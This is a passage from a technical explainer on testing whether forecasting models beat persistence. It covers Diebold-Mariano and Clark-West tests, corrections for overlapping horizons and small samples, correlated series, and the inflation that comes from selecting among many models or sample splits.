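where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ origins apart. If the two methods are equally accurate and there are many origins, the result lies outside ±1.96 only about 5 percent of the time.

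Suppose the bicycle shop's owner forecasts two months ahead from 12 successive monthly origins. The differences in absolute error are 2, 3, 2, −1, −2, 0, 2, 3, 3, 1, −1 and 0, so the model's error is one bicycle smaller on average. The variance of the differences is 2.83 and the covariance between neighbours is 1.50. This gives $\hat\omega^2$ = 2.83 + 2 × 1.50 = 5.83, a standard error of 0.70 and a test statistic of 1.43. If the owner ignored the covariance, the standard error would be 0.49 and the statistic 2.06, and the owner would judge the gain significant even though it could easily be luck.

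Diebold stresses that the test assumes only that the average, variance and covariances of the loss differences do not change over time. The losses themselves may drift, because a turbulent year raises the errors of both methods and much of the increase cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. He recommends plotting the differences to check the assumption. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the ordinary test can lose power when the accuracy gap changes over time, because those changes inflate the estimated variance. A model that beats persistence in recessions and loses to it in booms may therefore produce a small test statistic even if its average gain is real. Adding a recession indicator to the calculation would show the pattern.

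Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, argues that the test suits squared, absolute and scaled errors but not MAPE or SMAPE, because dividing by values near zero can make the average loss infinite. In his 10,000 simulations of series centred on zero, the statistics based on the percentage measures were far from normally distributed. The objection does not apply to the version of SMAPE that adds absolute values in the divisor, because its scores never exceed 200 percent.

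### Forecasts that share the same shocks

The covariances enter the formula because forecasts from neighbouring origins cover many of the same days or months. For a random walk, the error of persistence at lead 3 is

$$e_{t+3} = \varepsilon_{t+1} + \varepsilon_{t+2} + \varepsilon_{t+3}$$

from origin $t$, and $\varepsilon_{t+2} + \varepsilon_{t+3} + \varepsilon_{t+4}$ from the next origin. The two errors share two of their three shocks. In general, errors from origins $j$ periods apart share $h - j$ of their $h$ shocks, so their correlation is $1 - j/h$, and it reaches zero when the origins are $h$ periods apart. The sum in the formula therefore stops at $h-1$. With origins a week apart, as in Neupane's electricity benchmark, a forecast 30 days ahead shares shocks with those from the next four origins, so the sum should include four covariances.

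Overlap between the forecast periods greatly reduces the information in the errors. If the changes in a random walk are normally distributed, the squared errors of persistence from origins $j$ periods apart have a correlation of $(1 - j/h)^2$. At lead 12, an MSE from 120 monthly origins is then about as precise as one from 15 independent errors. Using one origin a year would remove the overlap but leave just ten errors, so it is better to use every origin and correct the standard error for the overlap.

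Stopping at $h-1$ is exactly right only if both methods use the available information as well as possible. A method that leaves a pattern in its errors, as persistence does on a series that returns to its mean, can have correlated losses even one step ahead. The autocorrelation of the differences shows whether the formula needs more terms.

### Small numbers of origins

With few origins, the estimated variance tends to be too small, and the test finds too many significant differences. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, introduced a correction that multiplies the statistic by

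$$\sqrt{\frac{K + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/K}{K}}$$

and compares the result with Student's $t$ distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the normal. With 24 origins, the factor is 0.98 at lead 1, 0.77 at lead 6 and 0.52 at lead 12. In the bicycle example, the statistic falls from 1.43 to 1.25, and the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.20.

The correction cannot help when the variance estimate is negative, which can happen because the estimated covariances can add up to less than zero. This was more common than Diebold and Mariano expected in simulations by Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), reported in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*. At lead 6, the estimate was negative about 20 percent of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40 percent of the time with eight. The paper lists four published studies that ran the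 test at lead 6 or beyond with fewer than 25 forecasts.

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero. The statistic is then infinite, so a two-sided test always gives a significant result. With eight forecasts at lead 6, this would happen in over 40 percent of cases even if the methods were equally accurate. Software that does this without warning can report a significant difference when the variance estimate has failed. Other estimators give less weight to covariances between distant origins and can't go negative. For forecasts several steps ahead, Harvey and colleagues got the best results from a test by Coroneo and Iacone, which estimates the variance differently and adjusts the thresholds to match.

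Even a perfectly calibrated test will miss small gains. In the first-order autoregression with $\varphi$ = 0.95, a forecaster who knew the process exactly could cut the one-step MSE of persistence by 2.5 percent. With normally distributed shocks, the Diebold-Mariano statistic would average 1.96 only after about 600 origins, or 50 years of monthly data. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that a model is no better than persistence. Monahan and da Silva had only about 24 errors per lead, so it is unsurprising that they could reject equal accuracy at just 83 of 425 stations.

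### Many windows and series, few independent trials

A backtest can produce thousands of results from very little independent evidence. In *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, Velichko and Mahmoud (2026) examined whether Google searches help to forecast pandemic indicators, and vice versa. They fitted and tested their models inside a 400-day window that they moved forward one day at a time, so neighbouring windows share 399 of their 400 days.

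Velichko and Mahmoud measured the effect of searches for "covid test" on the share of tests that came back positive, and one of their measures was positive in 72 percent of 435 windows. If the windows were independent, 72 percent would be about nine standard errors above half, far more than chance could plausibly explain. But the windows come from 834 days, enough for only two that don't overlap. Velichko and Mahmoud therefore use such percentages to describe how much of the period an effect lasted, and warn against counting the windows as independent replications.

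Series share shocks too, such as holidays and bad weather. If the loss differences of $N$ series have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent series. With 1,000 series and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 20. Adding more series never raises it above $1/\rho$, which is also 20. Only more origins, spread over more weather and more holidays, can improve the precision much further.

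Averaging each series' errors over its origins before testing deals with the overlap between forecasts from neighbouring origins. Ebrahim and colleagues did this in their backtest on 1,000 monthly series, where these forecasts overlapped by six months. The backtest had 2,932 combinations of series and origin, but they treated only the 1,000 series as independent. They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the series by the size of the difference between two methods and compares the total ranks of the wins and losses. TimesFM-3 was more accurate than automatic ARIMA on 52.6 percent of the series, but the difference was far from significant, with a p-value of 0.27 after a correction for multiple tests. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the methods were equally accurate. Their protocol had specified a Diebold-Mariano test, but they dropped it because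 it had no power with three origins per series.

This approach still treats the series as independent. That is reasonable for a mixed collection, but less so for the 101 US economic series that Ebrahim and colleagues forecast over the same 18 months. TimesFM-3 did badly on a few of them because it extended recent movements too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. When several interest rates fall together, a model can make the same mistake on each of them, and this approach counts those mistakes as independent.

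When series share shocks, the analyst can instead average the scaled losses across all series at each origin and apply the Diebold-Mariano test to the resulting sequence of loss differences, one per origin. The shared shocks then make the differences vary a lot from origin to origin, which correctly widens the standard error. This needs a reasonable number of origins, so it works for Neupane's 48 but not for the three in the M5 retail backtest by Sprangers and colleagues.

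Block resampling is an alternative that needs no variance formula. The analyst cuts the sequence of origins into blocks of consecutive origins, each longer than the overlap between forecasts, and draws blocks at random with replacement until the new sequence is as long as the original. Each draw includes all the series at those origins, which preserves the correlation between series as well as between nearby origins. Repeating this a few thousand times and recomputing the average difference each time shows how much it varies by chance. With 48 origins and blocks of six, there are only eight blocks to draw from, so the resulting confidence interval is rough and probably too narrow.

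### When persistence is a special case of the model

Many forecasting models give the same forecasts as persistence at particular parameter values. A first-order autoregression does so when $\varphi$ is 1, the drift forecast when its slope is zero, and simple exponential smoothing when $\alpha$ is 1. Statisticians say that persistence is nested in such a model. If the extra parameters are useless, the model is the same as persistence at the true parameter values. But the analyst has to estimate those values, and the estimation errors make the model's forecasts slightly worse than persistence.

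Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, worked out what this does to the comparison. Let $\Delta$ be the actual change in the series and $f$ the change that the model forecasts. Persistence forecasts no change, so its squared error is $\Delta^2$, and the difference in squared errors is

$$\Delta^2 - (\Delta - f)^2 = 2\Delta f - f^2$$

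If the model's extra terms are useless, its forecast changes $f$ are unrelated to the actual changes $\Delta$, and $2\Delta f$ averages zero. The remaining term, $-f^2$, is never positive. The expected difference is therefore negative, and a useless model should have a larger average squared error than persistence, not an equal one.

Persistence should have an MSE about 10 percent lower than a model that adds only an average change estimated from $R$ observations when $R$ is 10, and about 1 percent lower when $R$ is 100. This bias against the model is small, but so are the random differences between two nearly identical forecasts. Clark and West simulated a useless model with a constant and one slowly changing predictor, fitted to 120 observations and tested on 144. Persistence had the lower MSE in 90.3 percent of the simulations.

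An ordinary Diebold-Mariano test is therefore far too strict on the larger model. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, ran 48 sets of simulations in which the larger model's extra terms were useless. The test, set to reject equal accuracy 10 percent of the time, typically did so less than 1 percent of the time.

They correct this by adding the squared gap between the two forecasts back to the difference at each origin. When the smaller model is persistence, this cancels the $-f^2$ and leaves $2\Delta f$, which is positive whenever the model forecasts the right direction of change. The analyst averages these values and divides the average by its standard error, as in the Diebold-Mariano test. The test is one-sided, and the model passes at the 10 percent level if the result exceeds 1.282, or at the 5 percent level if it exceeds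 1.645. In the same simulations, the adjusted test at the 10 percent level typically rejected about 8 percent of the time.

Here the model forecasts a rise of 1 twice, and the series first rises by 3 and then falls by 2:

| Actual change | Forecast change | Squared error, persistence | Squared error, model | Difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| −2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | −5 | −4 |
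| Average | | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 1 |

The two methods have the same MSE, but the adjusted average is positive because a model with no predictive value would be expected to have a higher MSE than persistence. Two forecasts are far too few for a real test.

The adjustment can change the test's result. The 2004 paper also tested whether differences in interest rates between countries help predict monthly changes in four dollar exchange rates. Persistence had the lower MSE for the yen, the pound and the Swiss franc, and the model had the lower MSE only for the Canadian dollar. After the adjustment, the test rejected the random walk at the 5 percent level for the Canadian dollar and also for the Swiss franc, despite the model's higher MSE there.

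### Useful in principle or better in practice

Clark and West test whether the extra terms would improve the forecasts if their parameters were known exactly. A treasurer who must forecast the Swiss franc next month has to work with estimated parameters and would have little use for that result. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, argue that a forecaster needs to know which of two methods will be more accurate with the parameters as actually estimated. They define a method to include the model, the way of estimating it and the length of the fitting window.

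In its simplest form, their test uses the same statistic as Diebold and Mariano's, calculated from forecasts whose fitting window has a limited length. Because the window doesn't grow, estimation error never disappears and always counts against the model. The test also covers nested models. A fuller version tests whether anything known at the origin, such as which method did better last time, predicts which will do better next. If something does, the forecaster can use it to switch between the methods.

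The two tests can give different results for the autoregression with $\varphi$ = 0.95. When fitted to 78 observations, it has about the same expected MSE as persistence, as calculated earlier. With enough origins, Clark and West's test would detect the return to the mean, but Giacomini and White's test would have no difference in expected MSE to detect. If the model is fitted to only 40 observations, Giacomini and White's test should eventually favour persistence, while Clark and West's should still favour the model.

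| | Clark and West | Giacomini and White |
|---|---|---|
| What the test compares | Two models at their true parameter values | Two methods, including how they estimate parameters |
| If the extra terms are useless | The models count as equal | Persistence is more accurate |
| If the extra terms are useful but poorly estimated | The model can win despite a higher MSE | Persistence can win |
| Suitable use | Finding out whether a predictor carries any information | Choosing a method for the next forecast |

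Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, describe the second kind of test as more demanding, because the extra coefficients must be both nonzero and accurately estimated. A reader told that a model "significantly beats the random walk" should check which test the researchers used and whether the model's MSE was lower than the random walk's.

Diebold questions whether a backtest is the right way to test whether a model's extra parameters are zero. A test that uses the whole sample has more power than one that uses part of the data only for fitting, and he thinks backtests protect poorly against overfitting when comparing models. Giacomini and White agree that holding data back wastes information if the aim is to learn about true parameters when the process is stable. They defend backtests for choosing a forecasting method, especially when the process changes over time.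 Diebold also accepts backtests as a way to learn how forecasts performed in the past. The disagreement therefore has little practical effect for an analyst choosing between a model and persistence.

### The best of twenty useless models

All these tests assume that the analyst chose the model before seeing the results. Suppose an analyst tries 20 models that are all truly as accurate as persistence, and reports the one with the lowest error. If their results are independent and roughly normal, the best of the 20 is expected to be about 1.87 standard errors ahead of persistence, which is enough to pass a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

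| Models tried | Expected margin of the best, in standard errors | Chance that at least one passes a one-sided 5 percent test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 23% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |

Real models are rarely independent, because they forecast the same outcomes and are compared with the same persistence errors. A bad month for persistence makes them all look good. If the losses of the models and of persistence were all unrelated and equally variable, the shared baseline would give the 20 differences a correlation of 0.5. The best model's expected margin over persistence by chance would then be 1.32 standard errors. Twenty settings of one algorithm are even more alike, so searching among them exaggerates the best gain less than searching among 20 unrelated models.

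The simplest correction for testing several models divides the significance level by the number of models. For 20 models, a one-sided 5 percent test becomes a 0.25 percent test, and the threshold rises from 1.645 to 2.81. That is too strict when the models are similar. White's "reality check", published in 2000, resamples the backtest with every model's average gain set to zero, records the best result each time, and compares the best result from the actual backtest with those. Similar models produce similar results in each resample, so the threshold adjusts for their similarity. Both corrections work only if the analyst counts every model and setting tried, including those abandoned after a quick look.

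Choosing the date that divides fitting data from test data has a similar effect. In *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, Hansen and Timmermann (2012) studied a model with one useless extra parameter and a researcher who tries every split between 10 and 90 percent of the sample and reports the most favourable. A test at the 5 percent level rejects equal accuracy about 15 percent of the time. Searching only the splits between 80 and 90 percent still raises the rate above 10 percent. More extra parameters make the problem worse.

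Lucky results are most likely to come from late splits, which leave a short test period. Real gains are more likely to show with early splits, because the test has more power when the test period is long. A significant result from a short final stretch is therefore suspect unless the researchers can show that they fixed the split in advance. Hansen and Timmermann propose a corrected test that allows for the search over splits, much as Rossi and Inoue did for window lengths. They also point out that many researchers may carry out this search collectively by trying different splits on the same series, and that those with favourable results may influence what everyone else does.

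### Keeping the last origins for one test

The most direct protection against selection is to set aside a final stretch of origins until every choice is final. The analyst uses the earlier origins to choose the model, its settings, the window length, the refitting schedule, the error measure and the naive forecast. The analyst then runs the chosen method once on the final stretch, against the chosen baseline, and reports the result whatever it is. An ordinary test is valid there because nothing in that stretch influenced the choices.

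As with any split, the analyst should drop the earlier origins whose forecasts reach into the final stretch. With monthly data and a 12-month horizon, these are the last 11 of the earlier origins.

The gain over persistence will usually shrink in the final stretch, because the method that won the selection round was probably lucky as well as good. A smaller gain doesn't mean the method has stopped working. The final figure is the fairer estimate of its accuracy, and the difference between the two gains is roughly how much selection inflated the first.

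Reserving the last origins for a final test reduces precision. Suppose that a model's true average gain is 0.3 times the standard deviation of the loss differences, and that the backtest has 120 independent origins. A test on all 120 would give a statistic of about 3.3 on average, but a test on only the last 40 would give about 1.9, so a real gain would often fail to reach significance. Model selection also becomes less precise, because at most 80 origins remain for it. With monthly data and a long horizon, there may be too few origins for a useful final stretch. A correction that uses every origin, such as the reality check, may then be the better choice.

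A final stretch also gives a fair test only once. If the analyst changes the model after a disappointing result and tests it on the same stretch, that stretch has become part of the selection, and only new data can replace it.
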